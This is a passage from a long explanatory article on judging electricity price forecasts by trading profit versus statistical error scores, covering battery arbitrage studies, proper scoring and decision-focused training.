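| 1 | €20 | €20 |
| 2 | €25 | €80 |
| 3 | €90 | €30 |
| 4 | €100 | €100 |

With either set of prices, the owner of the one-hour battery buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 4, for an expected profit of €80. The profit does not reflect the forecast's errors of €55 and €60 in the two middle hours.

The owner of the two-hour battery should buy in hours 1 and 2 and sell in hours 3 and 4, which earns €72.50. The wrong forecast leads the owner to buy in hours 1 and 3 and sell in hours 2 and 4, which earns €7.50.

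Hirsch and Ziel construct full-day forecasts that have the correct expected prices in the cheapest and most expensive hours, and arbitrary values between those two prices in the other 22 hours. The arbitrary values don't affect the schedule of a one-hour battery, but the same forecasts give schedules that are far from optimal for two-hour and four-hour batteries.

Errors can also cancel out in forecasts of risk. Suppose the prices in the buying and selling hours each have a standard deviation of €20 per MWh, and their correlation is 0.5. The standard deviation of the profit is then also €20 per MWh. A forecaster who ignores the correlation and estimates each price's standard deviation as €14.14 gets the same figure for the profit, so a risk-averse owner who considers that pair of hours would see no difference between this forecast and a correct one.

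None of this costs money for someone who will only ever own a one-hour battery, but it matters when people use that battery's profits as evidence that one forecast is better than another in general.

### Seven models in the German market

Hirsch and Ziel then tested seven forecasting models on German day-ahead prices. They trained the models on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on 1,831 days, from 27 December 2018 to the end of 2023. Each model produced thousands of possible price paths for the next day. The battery held 10 MWh, lost 5% of the energy when charging and again when discharging, and took one, two or four hours to charge.

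The simplest model, climatology, draws its scenarios from past prices. The naive model takes the prices from a week earlier and adds randomly chosen past errors. LEAR is a linear regression that drops unhelpful inputs. Its two versions differ in how they simulate errors. DLENAR predicts a full distribution for each hour and allows for nonlinear effects of fuel costs and demand. Its three versions differ only in how they model the correlation between hours, so they have the same MAE and CRPS.

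| Model | MAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 69.77 | 56.32 |
| Naive | 34.49 | 29.24 |
| LEAR, resampled errors | 16.22 | 13.53 |
| LEAR, normal errors | 16.34 | 13.22 |
| DLENAR, all versions | 14.74 | 10.77 |

When the battery's owner maximised expected profit, the DLENAR models earned the most. They also had the best statistical scores, so a risk-neutral owner would have chosen the same models by either measure.

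Statistical scores and profit disagreed when the owner was cautious. Hirsch and Ziel modelled this caution by having the owner maximise the average profit in the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of scenarios. LEAR with resampled errors made the most money in the 10% and 25% cases, despite its worse scores, while DLENAR led only in the 50% case.

Hirsch and Ziel argue that the profit ranking is misleading here, because the owner had asked for protection against bad days and the LEAR forecasts misjudged that risk. In the most cautious setting, the daily result should fall below a predicted threshold on 10% of days. With LEAR's resampled errors, it did so on about 32%. With the DLENAR version that uses one set of correlations for all days, the figure was between about 16% and 19%, depending on the battery. (The caption to these results reverses the sign, but the discussion treats positive differences as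 too many bad days.)

This is a good objection to using total profit when the owner is trying to maximise something else. An economic score could still include risk, although a suitable one may be hard to find. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by its standard deviation, was surprisingly high for climatology, the worst model by MAE and CRPS, because that model's cautious schedules made small but steady profits.

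Hirsch and Ziel also tested how well all seven models had predicted the bad outcomes for the schedule chosen with each model. The DLENAR models predicted them best, even for schedules chosen with other models. This test uses the owner's decisions, yet it agrees with the statistical scores much better than total profit does.

The results also depended on the design of the trading test. Many studies allow a battery only one purchase and one sale a day. Allowing up to 24 bids made no difference when the owner of a one-hour battery maximised expected profit, but a cautious owner earned more by using the extra bids to spread trades over several hours. The one-trade limit made modelling the correlations look more valuable than it was and climatology look worse.

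Finally, Hirsch and Ziel ran the price-limit strategy on the German data. The DLENAR models again had the highest total profits and climatology the lowest, so the flaw in the strategy did not change which models ranked best and worst. However, nobody had designed these forecasts to exploit the flaw. The naive model earned nearly as much as LEAR with resampled errors, despite a CRPS more than twice as high. When they ranked the models by profit per MWh, the LEAR models came first with narrow price ranges and the DLENAR models with wide ones.

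### When profit is a proper score

Supporters of profit scores can reply that the gaming result comes from the price-limit strategy. A false forecast can beat an honest one under that strategy because a trader using it does not take the best action for the forecast. If the trader does take the best action, exaggeration no longer helps.

The proof is short for a virtual bidder who cares only about average profit and is too small to move prices. Let m be the true mean of the spread and c the trading cost per MWh. The bidder's position a is +1 for selling 1 MWh day-ahead, −1 for buying, and 0 for staying out. The expected profit is

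a × m − c × |a|.

The bidder doesn't know the true mean, m, so they use the reported distribution's mean, f, and choose the position a that maximises a × f − c × |a|. If the forecaster reports the true distribution, f equals m, so this position also maximises the true expected profit. A false report either leaves the position unchanged or replaces it with one whose true expected profit is no higher, so profit is a proper score.

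It isn't strictly proper, as an example with a true mean of +$9 and a cost of $5 shows.

| Reported mean | Position | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| +$9 (the truth) | Sell | $4 |
| +$60 | Sell | $4 |
| +$2 | None | $0 |
| −$8 | Buy | −$14 |

The forecaster who reports +$60 does as well as the honest one. Any distribution with a mean above $5 would, whatever its shape.

Dawid and Musio give the general version of this proof, which covers any decision in which the user takes the best action under the reported distribution. For a risk-averse trader, the score must measure whatever the trader is maximising rather than plain profit. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) adds the converse for events with a finite number of outcomes: every proper score corresponds to some decision problem. The two camps therefore differ less than they seem to, because choosing a proper statistical score also means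 choosing a decision, though perhaps not one that anybody faces.

The gaming result is therefore a reason to reject the price-limit strategy and any other rule that makes poor use of an honest forecast. But every rule loses information, because a bidder with only three possible positions will take the same position for many different distributions.

### Does the ranking hold for another bidder?

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) work out in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* which decisions squared error represents. They consider an investor who can pay a fixed cost θ for an uncertain return y and does so if the forecast x is above θ. The investor's regret is the profit with perfect foresight minus the actual profit. It equals the distance between y and θ if θ lies between x and y, and zero otherwise.

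A virtual bidder has two such thresholds, +c for selling and −c for buying, and its total regret is the sum of the regrets at each. In the first hour of the earlier four-hour example, forecast A was −$3, the actual spread was +$6 and the cost was $2. Both thresholds lie between −$3 and +$6, so the regret is $4 + $8 = $12, which matches the trading result because the bidder lost $8 when it could have made $4. Forecast B was +$30, and neither threshold lies between +$6 and +$30, so its regret is zero.

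Adding up the regret over every possible threshold between x and y gives

(y − x)² ÷ 2.

Squared error is therefore twice the total regret of investors, with one at every possible threshold. This is why RMSE ranked A above B. B's exaggerated forecast did not harm a bidder with a $2 cost, but it would have led one with a $20 cost to sell at a spread of $6 and lose $14. RMSE counts that loss even if no such bidder exists.

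A ranking of forecasts by one bidder's profit may be wrong for another bidder, although a bidder who knows their own cost has little reason to care about the others. The two invented forecasts below are evaluated at the New York fee of about ten cents and at the $5 cost in the Texas study.

| | Forecast C | Forecast D |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction when the spread was +$3 | +$2 | −$2 |
| Prediction when the spread was +$3 | +$2 | −$2 |
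| Prediction when the spread was −$3 | −$2 | +$2 |
| Prediction when the spread was +$12 | +$2 | +$12 |
| Profit at a cost of $0.10 | $20.60 | $2.60 |
| Profit at a cost of $5 | $0 | $7 |
| MAE | $3.25 | $3.75 |
| RMSE | $5.07 | $4.33 |

The low-cost bidder should choose C because it always predicts the direction correctly, while the high-cost bidder should choose D because it identifies the only spread worth trading. MAE and RMSE also rank the forecasts differently, so switching to a statistical score doesn't determine which one is better.

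Even scores that reward the same summary can rank forecasts differently. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) points out that squared error is one of infinitely many scores that reward the mean, and that the evaluator's choice among them can change which of two forecasts ranks higher. According to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), which restates a result by the econometrician Andrew Patton, all such scores are guaranteed to agree only if both forecasts are correctly specified and one forecaster has all the information the other has. Real electricity models rarely meet either condition.

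An evaluator can still check whether a particular ranking holds for every bidder. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecast's average regret against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecast has the lower regret at every threshold, it earned at least as much over the test period for every bidder who trades this way, whatever their cost. If the lines cross, as they would for C and D, the better forecast depends on the bidder's cost.

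Profit rankings also change with the trading strategy, even within one market. *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of producing price ranges for the Irish market. In the balancing market, one method came first, with €3,923, when the battery could buy and sell once every eight hours, but fifth, with €15,061, when it could trade frequently. However, the ensemble that O'Connor and colleagues proposed came first or second under both strategies in both the day-ahead and balancing markets.

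This matters to a company that buys one price forecast for several departments. Suppose its one-hour battery earned as much as possible with the wrong forecast from the four-hour battery example, so the company chose that forecast. Another department, which runs a water plant, uses the same forecast to find the two cheapest hours for pumping and picks hours 1 and 3. At 1 MWh an hour, the expected electricity bill is €110 instead of €45. Hirsch and Ziel accept that profit can be enough when a forecast has a single, stable use. For a company whose assets may change, they favour a general-purpose forecast, and they recommend strictly proper scores alongside tests of the decisions and the profit.

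## The case for building the decision into the forecast's own loss

Profit scores and statistical scores both judge a model after training. Training adjusts the model to minimize its average loss, where the loss is a formula for how bad each prediction was. A third group of researchers wants to include the trade in this formula, so that the model is most accurate where errors cost money. They either add a penalty for mistakes that a trader would regret or calculate the loss from the trader's decision itself.

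### A penalty for predicting the wrong side

Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, a working paper revised in February 2025, take the first approach for a battery. Let y be the actual price difference between two hours, after energy losses, and f the predicted difference. Their directional loss is

|y − f| + max(0, −3yf).

If y and f have the same sign, the second term is zero and only the absolute error remains. If the signs differ, the second term adds a penalty. Suppose the actual difference is +€10 per MWh and two forecasts each miss it by €20:

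| | Forecast of +€30 | Forecast of −€10 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 20 | 20 |
| Squared error | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong-side penalty | 0 | 300 |
| Directional loss | 20 | 320 |

MAE and RMSE are the same for both forecasts, but the directional loss is 16 times as high for the one on the wrong side.

Serafin and Weron say they chose the factor of 3 arbitrarily, and point out that it makes the directional loss equal to the squared error when the two values are 2 and −2. The strength of the penalty also depends on the unit, because the absolute error is in euros and the penalty is in euros squared. In cents per kilowatt-hour, the same prices are a tenth as large and the two losses become 2 and 5, so the wrong-sided forecast is only two and a half times as bad.

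The unit of price can change what the model learns to predict. Suppose the price difference is +€60 per MWh with 90% probability and −€10 with 10%, so trading earns €53 on average. If prices are in euros per MWh, the forecast with the lowest expected directional loss is zero, and a battery owner who followed it would never trade. If they are in cents per kWh, the best forecast is 6 cents, which is €60 per MWh.

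Serafin and Weron reduce this problem by rescaling their data. They subtract the average from each variable, divide by its standard deviation and compress the extreme values. They appear to apply the loss to these rescaled numbers, in which case switching from euros to cents makes no difference. But zero on the new scale corresponds to the average price difference. If that average is €40, a forecast of €30 and an outcome of €50 incur the penalty because they fall on opposite sides of it, although both are positive.

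Even without rescaling, the penalty uses the wrong threshold for a battery with operating costs. Suppose a cycle of charging and discharging costs €100. If the forecast price difference is +€110, the owner trades, and loses €70 if the actual difference is +€30. The loss function gives this forecast a score of 80, with no penalty because both differences are positive. It gives a worse score of 85 to a forecast of −€5 when the outcome is +€5, although the owner is right not to trade.

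### Four years of German battery trading

Serafin and Weron tested the directional loss on German day-ahead prices from 2021 to 2024. They used two types of regression, one that predicted all 24 hourly prices and one that predicted the price difference between each pair of hours. They trained both types on squared, absolute and percentage errors, but used the directional loss only for the type that predicted differences. They re-estimated each regression every day on the previous 1,092 days. The battery could trade about 1 MWh and complete one cycle a day, and it traded only if the predicted gain exceeded a threshold between €40 and €100.

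They also tried the pinball loss, which trains a model to predict a chosen quantile. At the 10% level, the model predicts a price difference that the actual difference should exceed nine times out of ten. An owner who uses this forecast trades only when even a pessimistic prediction exceeds the threshold.

The directional loss most often gave the highest profit per trade and the highest Sharpe ratio. Low-quantile pinball losses were about as consistent. Under both, the owner traded less often than under squared or absolute errors, so some of the directional loss's success may come from more selective trading rather than better predictions of direction.

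The ranking by total profit depended on the year and on the cost of a cycle:

| Cost per cycle | Highest total profit |
|---|---|
| €0 | The models that traded most often |
| €50 | Squared error in 2022, directional loss in 2023 and 2024, no clear winner in 2021 |
| €100 | Squared error in 2022, directional loss and low-quantile pinball losses in 2023 and 2024, and to some extent in 2021 |

In 2022, at the height of the energy crisis, the squared-error model that predicted price differences directly performed best. Prices were so volatile that year that many trades were profitable even at a cost of €100 per cycle. In 2021 and 2023, the best models barely made money at that cost, and a badly chosen model or threshold led to large losses.

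The €100 figure is the price of the battery cells spread over their life. At €300 per kWh, 1 MWh of cells costs €300,000, and Serafin and Weron assume the cells last 3,000 cycles. The figure leaves out installation and construction. They added the €50 case because they expect costs to fall.

An invented example shows why operating costs change the ranking of the models. Before those costs, model A leads to 200 trades a year that gain €90 each on average, and model B leads to 80 that gain €130 each.

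| Cost per cycle | A, total profit | B, total profit | A, profit per trade | B, profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €18,000 | €10,400 | €90 | €130 |
| €50 | €8,000 | €6,400 | €40 | €80 |
| €100 | −€2,000 | €2,400 | −€10 | €30 |

Total profit is the number of trades multiplied by the difference between the average gain and the cost per cycle. A higher cost therefore reduces total profit more for A, which trades more often, and B overtakes A when the cost reaches about €63. The cost reduces both models' profit per trade by the same amount, so it never changes their ranking by profit per trade.

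In 2021, some models beat perfect foresight on profit per trade. The perfect-foresight rule uses the actual prices, but it still trades whenever the gain exceeds the threshold, even if the threshold is below the cost of a cycle. Serafin and Weron give the example of a €50 threshold and a €100 cost. If the true gain is €55, the rule trades and loses €45. A model that predicts a gain of €49 doesn't trade, so its error raises its average profit per trade.

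A threshold equal to the cost would prevent these losses, but a model could still have a higher average profit per trade than perfect foresight. Suppose each trade costs €100 and two days offer gains of €200 and €110. Perfect foresight trades on both days and earns €100 and €10 after costs, an average of €55. A model that misses the second day averages €100 per trade but earns €10 less in total.

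Serafin and Weron recommend profit per trade and the Sharpe ratio because total profit favours frequent trading, which is a problem when a study ignores costs. But once the calculation includes the full cost of a cycle, an extra trade that earns €10 makes the owner richer even if it lowers the average profit per trade. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, which uses the same battery rule with a threshold and cycle cost of 50, has an example from New England in 2022. The simplest model earned the most per trade, $31.91, but made only 35 trades, for a total of $1,117. Another model earned $27.57 per trade on 60 trades, for a total of $1,654, so a battery owner would prefer it. The stronger evidence for the directional loss is therefore its lead in total profit in 2023 and 2024, at both €50 and €100 per cycle.

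A similar loss also raised profits in Japan. Cai, Mae and Matsuhashi's *Profit-Oriented Electricity Price Forecast Method for Demand Responses* adds a penalty to the squared error when the predicted price rises from one half-hour to the next while the actual price falls, or the reverse. From June to October 2023, a battery using these forecasts earned 6% more than one using a network trained on squared error alone. Its share of the profit possible with perfect foresight rose from 66% to 70%, before operating costs. The result depended on the penalty's weight and on a setting for how sharply it separates rises from falls. With some settings the timing of the predicted peaks and dips hardly improved, and too much weight badly damaged the fit to actual prices.

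### Training on regret

Decision-focused learning replaces these hand-made penalties with the cost of the decision itself. For a battery, each round of training has five steps:

1. The model predicts the next day's prices from data available before the auction.
2. An optimisation program finds the schedule that would earn the most if the predictions were correct.
3. The program calculates what that schedule earns at the actual prices.
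4. It subtracts this from the perfect-foresight profit. The difference is the regret.
5. The computer adjusts the model to reduce the average regret over the training days.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage*, write the regret of a forecast f when the actual prices are y as

regret = profit at y from the schedule that is best for y − profit at y from the schedule that is best for f.

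Suppose a battery can buy 1 MWh in one hour and sell it in a later one, with no costs or energy losses.

| Hour | Actual price | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30 | €35 |
| 2 | €40 | €30 |
| 3 | €80 | €85 |
| 4 | €90 | €70 |

The best trade is to buy in hour 1 and sell in hour 4, which earns €60. The forecast leads the owner to buy in hour 2 and sell in hour 3, which earns €40, so the regret is €20.

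Step 5 is the hard part. Training normally works by checking whether a small change in a prediction would reduce the loss. If the prediction for hour 2 rises from €30 to €34, the schedule and the regret stay the same. When it passes €35, the owner switches to buying in hour 1 and the regret drops to €10. Because regret is flat almost everywhere between such jumps, it can rarely be used to work out which way to adjust the model.

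Researchers therefore train on a substitute. As *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) explains, a substitute needs a slope that training can follow, and it should fall as regret falls. One of the first and most widely used is the SPO+ loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, derived for decisions whose cost or profit is linear in the unknown prices. For a trader maximising profit, it is

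(best profit if prices were 2f − y) − 2 × (profit at prices f from the schedule that is best for y) + (best profit at prices y).

This loss is never less than the regret. It is also convex, so it has no false low points where training could get stuck.

The formula is much simpler for a virtual bidder who always trades 1 MWh and pays no costs. If the actual spread y is positive, it becomes

max(0, 2y − 4f).

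For an actual spread of +$10:

| Predicted spread | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|
| +$10 | $0 | $0 |
| +$2 | $0 | $12 |
| −$10 | $20 | $60 |

The loss falls as the prediction rises, reaches zero when the prediction is half the actual spread, and stays at zero for any higher prediction. Unlike the directional loss, SPO+ scales in proportion to prices, so switching from dollars to cents multiplies every loss by 100 and leaves the best forecast unchanged.

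But the forecast with the lowest expected SPO+ loss is not always the one with the lowest expected regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising the expected SPO+ loss also minimises the expected regret if the uncertain values have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Spreads are often far from symmetric. In the earlier ten-hour example, the spread was +$3 nine times and −$60 once, for a mean of −$3.30, so a bidder should buy day-ahead. If one forecast has to cover all ten hours, the SPO+ loss is lowest at +$1.50, where it averages $12.60, compared with $27.96 at the mean. A bidder who followed the +$1.50 forecast would sell every hour and lose $33 before costs. Minimising squared error would have led the bidder to buy, because it gives the mean as the forecast.

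### When the model is too simple

When profit is linear in prices, decision-focused training cannot improve on a model that predicts expected prices perfectly. The case for the method is that real models are too simple to predict them perfectly under all conditions, so it matters where they make their errors.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with a driver choosing between two roads. The cost of each road is a curved function of one known variable, but the model can fit only a straight line to each. With 20 observations, the least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross at the wrong point, so the driver sometimes takes the more expensive road. The decision-focused lines fit the data very poorly but cross in the right place, so the driver always takes the cheaper road. In simulations of larger networks, the advantage of decision-focused training grew as the straight-line model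 described the true costs less accurately.

Liu (2026) warns in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that decision-focused training can need more data than ordinary training when the model can represent the true relationship. In the battery example, moving the hour 2 prediction from €30 to €34 brought it closer to the actual price but did not change regret. Training on squared error would have rewarded that improvement.

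Sang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of squared error and a substitute for regret, to try to get the benefits of both. In their tests, this earned a battery more than training on prediction errors alone. But they picked the test days at random, so the training data could include days after the ones being predicted, which a walk-forward test would prevent.

### Five decision-focused forecasts in India

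*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, November 2026) ran a stricter test. It simulated a 1 MW battery with four hours of storage on the Indian day-ahead market, which sets a price for every 15 minutes, and compared five decision-focused models with ordinary forecasts. Four of the five used SPO+, and all five included a squared-error term. The main test covered 1,158 days from July 2023 to August 2026, after a separate year for choosing the settings. With perfect foresight, the battery would have earned about Rs 6.67 million a year.

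| Forecast | Regret per year | Share of perfect-foresight profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three ordinary forecasts | Rs 243,000 | 3.6% |
| Best decision-focused model, a neural network | Rs 290,000 | 4.3% |
| Ordinary regression | Rs 317,000 | 4.8% |
| Worst decision-focused model | Rs 350,000 | 5.2% |
| Yesterday's prices | Rs 414,000 | 6.2% |

The best decision-focused model earned Rs 28,000 a year more than the regression, or about 0.4% of perfect-foresight profit. But a simple average of three ordinary forecasts earned Rs 47,000 a year more than the decision-focused model, or about 0.7%. Neither choosing the decision-focused settings with hindsight nor using 13 times as much training closed the gap.

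These percentages are small partly because the market was easy to trade. A trader who assumed that tomorrow's prices would equal today's would have earned almost 94% of the maximum profit. Some of the remaining regret is unavoidable because it comes from events nobody could predict the day before. The simple average's lead is more substantial when measured by regret, which is 16% lower than the best decision-focused model's.

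The comparison may make the average look better than it is, because Mukherjee and Panda had first noticed how well it did in earlier work on the same data. They then ran a new test on 53 days in September and October 2026, using rules they had fixed before calculating any forecasts for those days. The ordinary regression had the lowest regret. No decision-focused model beat it or the average, although most of the differences from the average were too small to rule out chance.

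Decision-focused training did better in Mukherjee and Panda's German test, which used prices from 2016 and 2017. The neural network cut regret from the regression's €3,041 a year to €2,425, a gain of nearly 7% of perfect-foresight profit. The average of ordinary forecasts again had the lowest regret, at €2,257, but its lead over the neural network could have been due to chance. Decision-focused training can therefore improve greatly on a weak starting model, but combining several ordinary forecasts may do as much with less effort.

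### How a more accurate forecast erased the profit

Mukherjee and Panda also found a problem with adjusting forecasts after training. India caps day-ahead prices, so an operator might reasonably replace any prediction above the cap with the cap itself. This step, called projection, never increases the forecast's error, but it can remove a profitable trade.

In their example, a battery can buy in the first period and sell in the second, with total trading costs of 4 and a price cap of 10.

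| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Mean squared error | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prices | 5 | 10 | | |
| Original forecast | 7 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| Forecast after projection | 7 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The original forecast shows a difference of 7, so the battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. After projection the difference is 3, which does not cover the costs, so the battery stays idle. The SPO+ loss of the original forecast is zero, so training would not have changed it.

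Decision-focused forecasts are prone to this because adding the same amount to every price hardly changes the regret, so training on regret does little to keep the overall price level realistic. In the first year of the Indian data, the simplest SPO+ model's predictions averaged about Rs 2,450 per MWh too high. The price cap was Rs 12,000 for most of that year and Rs 10,000 for the rest, and projection then flattened many of the predicted peaks.

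Most of the excess came from stopping the training too early. Increasing the number of training steps per update from 150 to 5,000 reduced the excess to about Rs 430 and the regret from Rs 660,000 to Rs 458,000. The ordinary regression still had slightly lower regret, at Rs 445,000. Mukherjee and Panda recommend taking the average price level from a separate model and using decision-focused training only for how prices vary within the day.

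### Computing cost and unrealistic prices

Decision-focused training needs more computing than ordinary training because the program has to solve a scheduling problem for every training day it processes. This is manageable for one battery. The 5,000-step version in India solved about a million such problems over a year of updates, in under seven minutes on a single processor core. Liu lists computing as a serious obstacle for larger problems, where each schedule can take much longer to find. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey, tests eleven methods on seven problems, including some methods that avoid calculating slopes through the optimisation.

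Sometimes a researcher can work out the loss in advance, as with the virtual bidder's formula above, so that training doesn't require solving the decision problem. *Deriving Loss Function for Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023) derives such a loss for an operator who schedules wind power. The resulting forecasts had a higher RMSE than ordinary ones but led to lower operating costs, and they took less computing to train than those from a comparable method without the formula. A different scheduling problem would need a new derivation.

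The forecasts can also be hard to interpret. In the two-road example, the predicted costs were useless as estimates of the actual costs. A battery owner could use such a forecast to choose hours, but not to estimate tomorrow's revenue or notice that the model has gone wrong. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest adding some squared error to the loss, which pulls the predictions back towards actual values, but then the user must also choose how much weight to give each part.

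*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) argues that the method is interpretable when the model is a linear regression, because a user can still read the coefficients and trace how each input affects the decision. A battery owner could see, for example, that a forecast of strong wind at noon moves the purchase to that hour. The coefficients would not show whether the predicted noon price was realistic.

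## Does a smaller forecast error earn more money?

A forecast with a much smaller error than another usually earns more. Among reasonably good forecasts, error is a poor guide to which one will earn a battery owner the most in a day-ahead market. It is a better guide in markets where the trader pays according to the size of each forecast error.

### The same error, very different profits

*Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on batteries. It begins with two day-ahead price forecasts that both have an RMSE of €10 and an MAE of €9. A battery owner earns €24.68 with the first forecast and €0.16 with the second.

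The first forecast's errors all have the same sign, so the predicted price curve has nearly the right shape at the wrong height. The second forecast follows the shape less closely. Oddly, the second comes closer to the right hours. It misses the cheapest and most expensive hours by an average of 1.5 hours, compared with 6.5 for the first. But the actual prices in the first forecast's hours are within €0.91 of the best available, on average, while the second forecast's are €13.50 away. (The formulas in the paper add the two misses together, but these figures fit the profits only if they are averages.)

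### 192 forecasts and two batteries

Maciejowska and colleagues then compared 192 forecasts of German day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024. They used three types of model: a linear regression, a small neural network with the same inputs, and LEAR, the regression that drops unhelpful inputs. Each type had eight versions, which differed, for example, in whether they predicted the price itself or its deviation from the day's average. They trained each version on seven lengths of history, from 56 to 1,460 days, and averaged those seven forecasts to make an eighth.

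Both batteries hold 3 MWh. One takes an hour to charge and the other takes three. Each buys and sells once a day, whatever the forecast, and for the one-hour battery the profit per MWh is

0.97 × selling price − buying price ÷ 0.98 − €23.26.

The last figure is the operating cost, €11.63 for charging and the same again for discharging.

Besides RMSE and MAE, they calculated four measures of the forecast's daily shape and choice of hours:

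- Rank correlation compares the order of the 24 predicted prices with the order of the 24 actual prices. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.
- Error dispersion is the logarithm of the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix. It falls when the errors get smaller or move together. For two hours whose errors each have a variance of 100, the determinant is 10,000 if the errors are unrelated and 1,900 if their correlation is 0.9.
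- Min-max hour deviation is the number of hours between the predicted and actual cheapest hours, plus the same for the most expensive hours.
- Min-max price deviation replaces those hours with money. It is the extra cost of buying in the predicted cheapest hour instead of the actual one, plus the income lost by selling in the predicted most expensive hour.

The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the 192 forecasts matched their ranking by profit, averaged over rolling one-year periods. For every measure except rank correlation, lower values are better, so a useful one should have a correlation with profit close to −1.

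| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Error dispersion | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Min-max hour deviation | −0.76 | −0.84 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Min-max price deviation | −0.96 | −0.90 |

If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.17 means that the more accurate of two randomly chosen forecasts would also be the more profitable one about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.80, the forecast with the better rank correlation would be more profitable about 80% of the time.

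### Three reasons for caution

The 192 forecasts are quite similar, which weakens any correlation with accuracy, just as height is a poor guide to weight among adults of nearly the same height. The results for each model type fit this explanation. The correlation between MAE and the one-hour battery's profit was −0.38 for both the linear regressions and the neural networks, which produced the most varied forecasts, but almost zero for LEAR.

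However, the same similarity should also have weakened the link between rank correlation and profit, which was above 0.8 for all three types. So the similarity may explain why MAE did badly, but not why rank correlation did so much better.

The measure with the best result, min-max price deviation, is almost the same thing as profit. If the one-hour battery trades in the predicted cheapest and most expensive hours, the profit it loses compared with perfect foresight is

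0.97 × shortfall in the selling price + excess in the buying price ÷ 0.98.

Min-max price deviation is the same sum without the 0.97 and the 0.98. The −0.96 correlation therefore results mostly from how the measure and the profit are calculated, and anyone with the data to calculate the measure could calculate the profit instead. The measure tracks profit less closely for the three-hour battery, whose profit depends on six hours.

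Rank correlation is a more independent measure, but its link to the one-hour battery's profit fell to 0.26 by the end of 2024, while for the three-hour battery it stayed above 0.62. Rank correlation also does not account for how much money each mistake costs. Suppose the actual prices in four hours are €20, €60, €65 and €100. One forecast swaps the middle two prices and another swaps the last two. Both have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the actual prices. The first leads the owner to buy at €20 and sell at €100, a gain of €80 before costs, while the second leads to a sale at €65 and a gain of €45.

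Min-max hour deviation worsened even more, which Maciejowska and colleagues attribute to solar power. Germany now often has two cheap periods a day, one at night and one around midday. A forecast that picks 3 a.m. when the lowest price is at 1 p.m. is ten hours off but may cost the owner almost nothing.

The trading rule also favours measures of shape because it requires the battery to trade every day. Suppose the lowest and highest prices are €20 and €100, and a forecast predicts €40 and €80 for those hours. An owner who must trade loses nothing from this error. An owner who trades only when the predicted difference exceeds €50, as in some of Serafin and Weron's tests, would not trade and would miss an actual difference of €80. The forecast could still have a perfect rank correlation with the actual prices.

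### What a better forecast was worth

The one-hour battery's average daily profits, in euros per MWh, show how much was at stake:

| Year | Worst forecast | Average of all forecasts | Best forecast | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.45 | 3.38 | 4.32 | 6.23 |
| 2021 | 33.63 | 40.62 | 43.57 | 47.43 |
| 2022 | 115.52 | 129.45 | 134.05 | 143.18 |
| 2023 | 52.32 | 58.31 | 60.22 | 65.44 |
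| 2024 | 83.38 | 94.37 | 102.57 | 109.05 |

In 2024, trading on the worst forecast earned 76% of the profit possible with perfect foresight, compared with 87% for the average forecast and 94% for the best. For a 3 MWh battery, using the best forecast earned about €21,000 more over the year than using the worst, and about €9,000 more than using the average. These are useful sums for a battery of that size, but the owner would not have known in January which forecast would be best.

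Profit depended far more on the year than on the forecast. The worst forecast in 2024 earned almost 20 times as much as the best one in 2020.

Shares of perfect-foresight profit can mislead when costs take up most of the income. In 2020, the average forecast captured only 54%, which looks much worse than in 2024. But adding the €23.26 operating cost back to both the forecast profit and the perfect-foresight profit raises the share to 90% in 2020 and 89% in 2024. The forecasts were about equally useful for choosing hours in both years, but low prices in 2020 left little profit after costs.

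The percentage of maximum profit a forecast achieves also depends on where the scale starts. Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, report that their forecasts reached 80% to 96% of the maximum profit in a German battery test. Their scale runs from the worst possible trades, which would have lost €21,425, to perfect foresight, which would have earned €13,587. On that scale, an owner who never traded would score 61%. If zero profit counted as 0%, their forecasts would score about 48% to 90%.

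### When large differences in accuracy pay

A comparison of seven forecasting methods in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* shows that very inaccurate forecasts can still be costly. The paper found no apparent link between RMSE and profit per trade in Germany, but total profit gives a different picture. These are the results for the German battery, with accuracy measured by RMSE:

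| Year | Least accurate method | Most accurate method | Highest profit of any method | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €5,028 | €5,125 | €5,534 | €7,756 |
| 2022 | €23,200 | €24,439 | €24,896 | €29,759 |
| 2023 | €7,490 | €7,801 | €8,084 | €10,932 |
| 2024 | €19,613 | €20,553 | €20,624 | €25,659 |

The least accurate method earned the least every year, but the most accurate method never earned the most. The owner could therefore have used RMSE to reject the least profitable method, but not to pick the most profitable one.

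The link was less reliable in New England. In 2023, the least accurate method earned $295, while a slightly more accurate one earned $148. But the two methods made only 18 and 25 trades that year, so a few lucky or unlucky trades could explain the difference.

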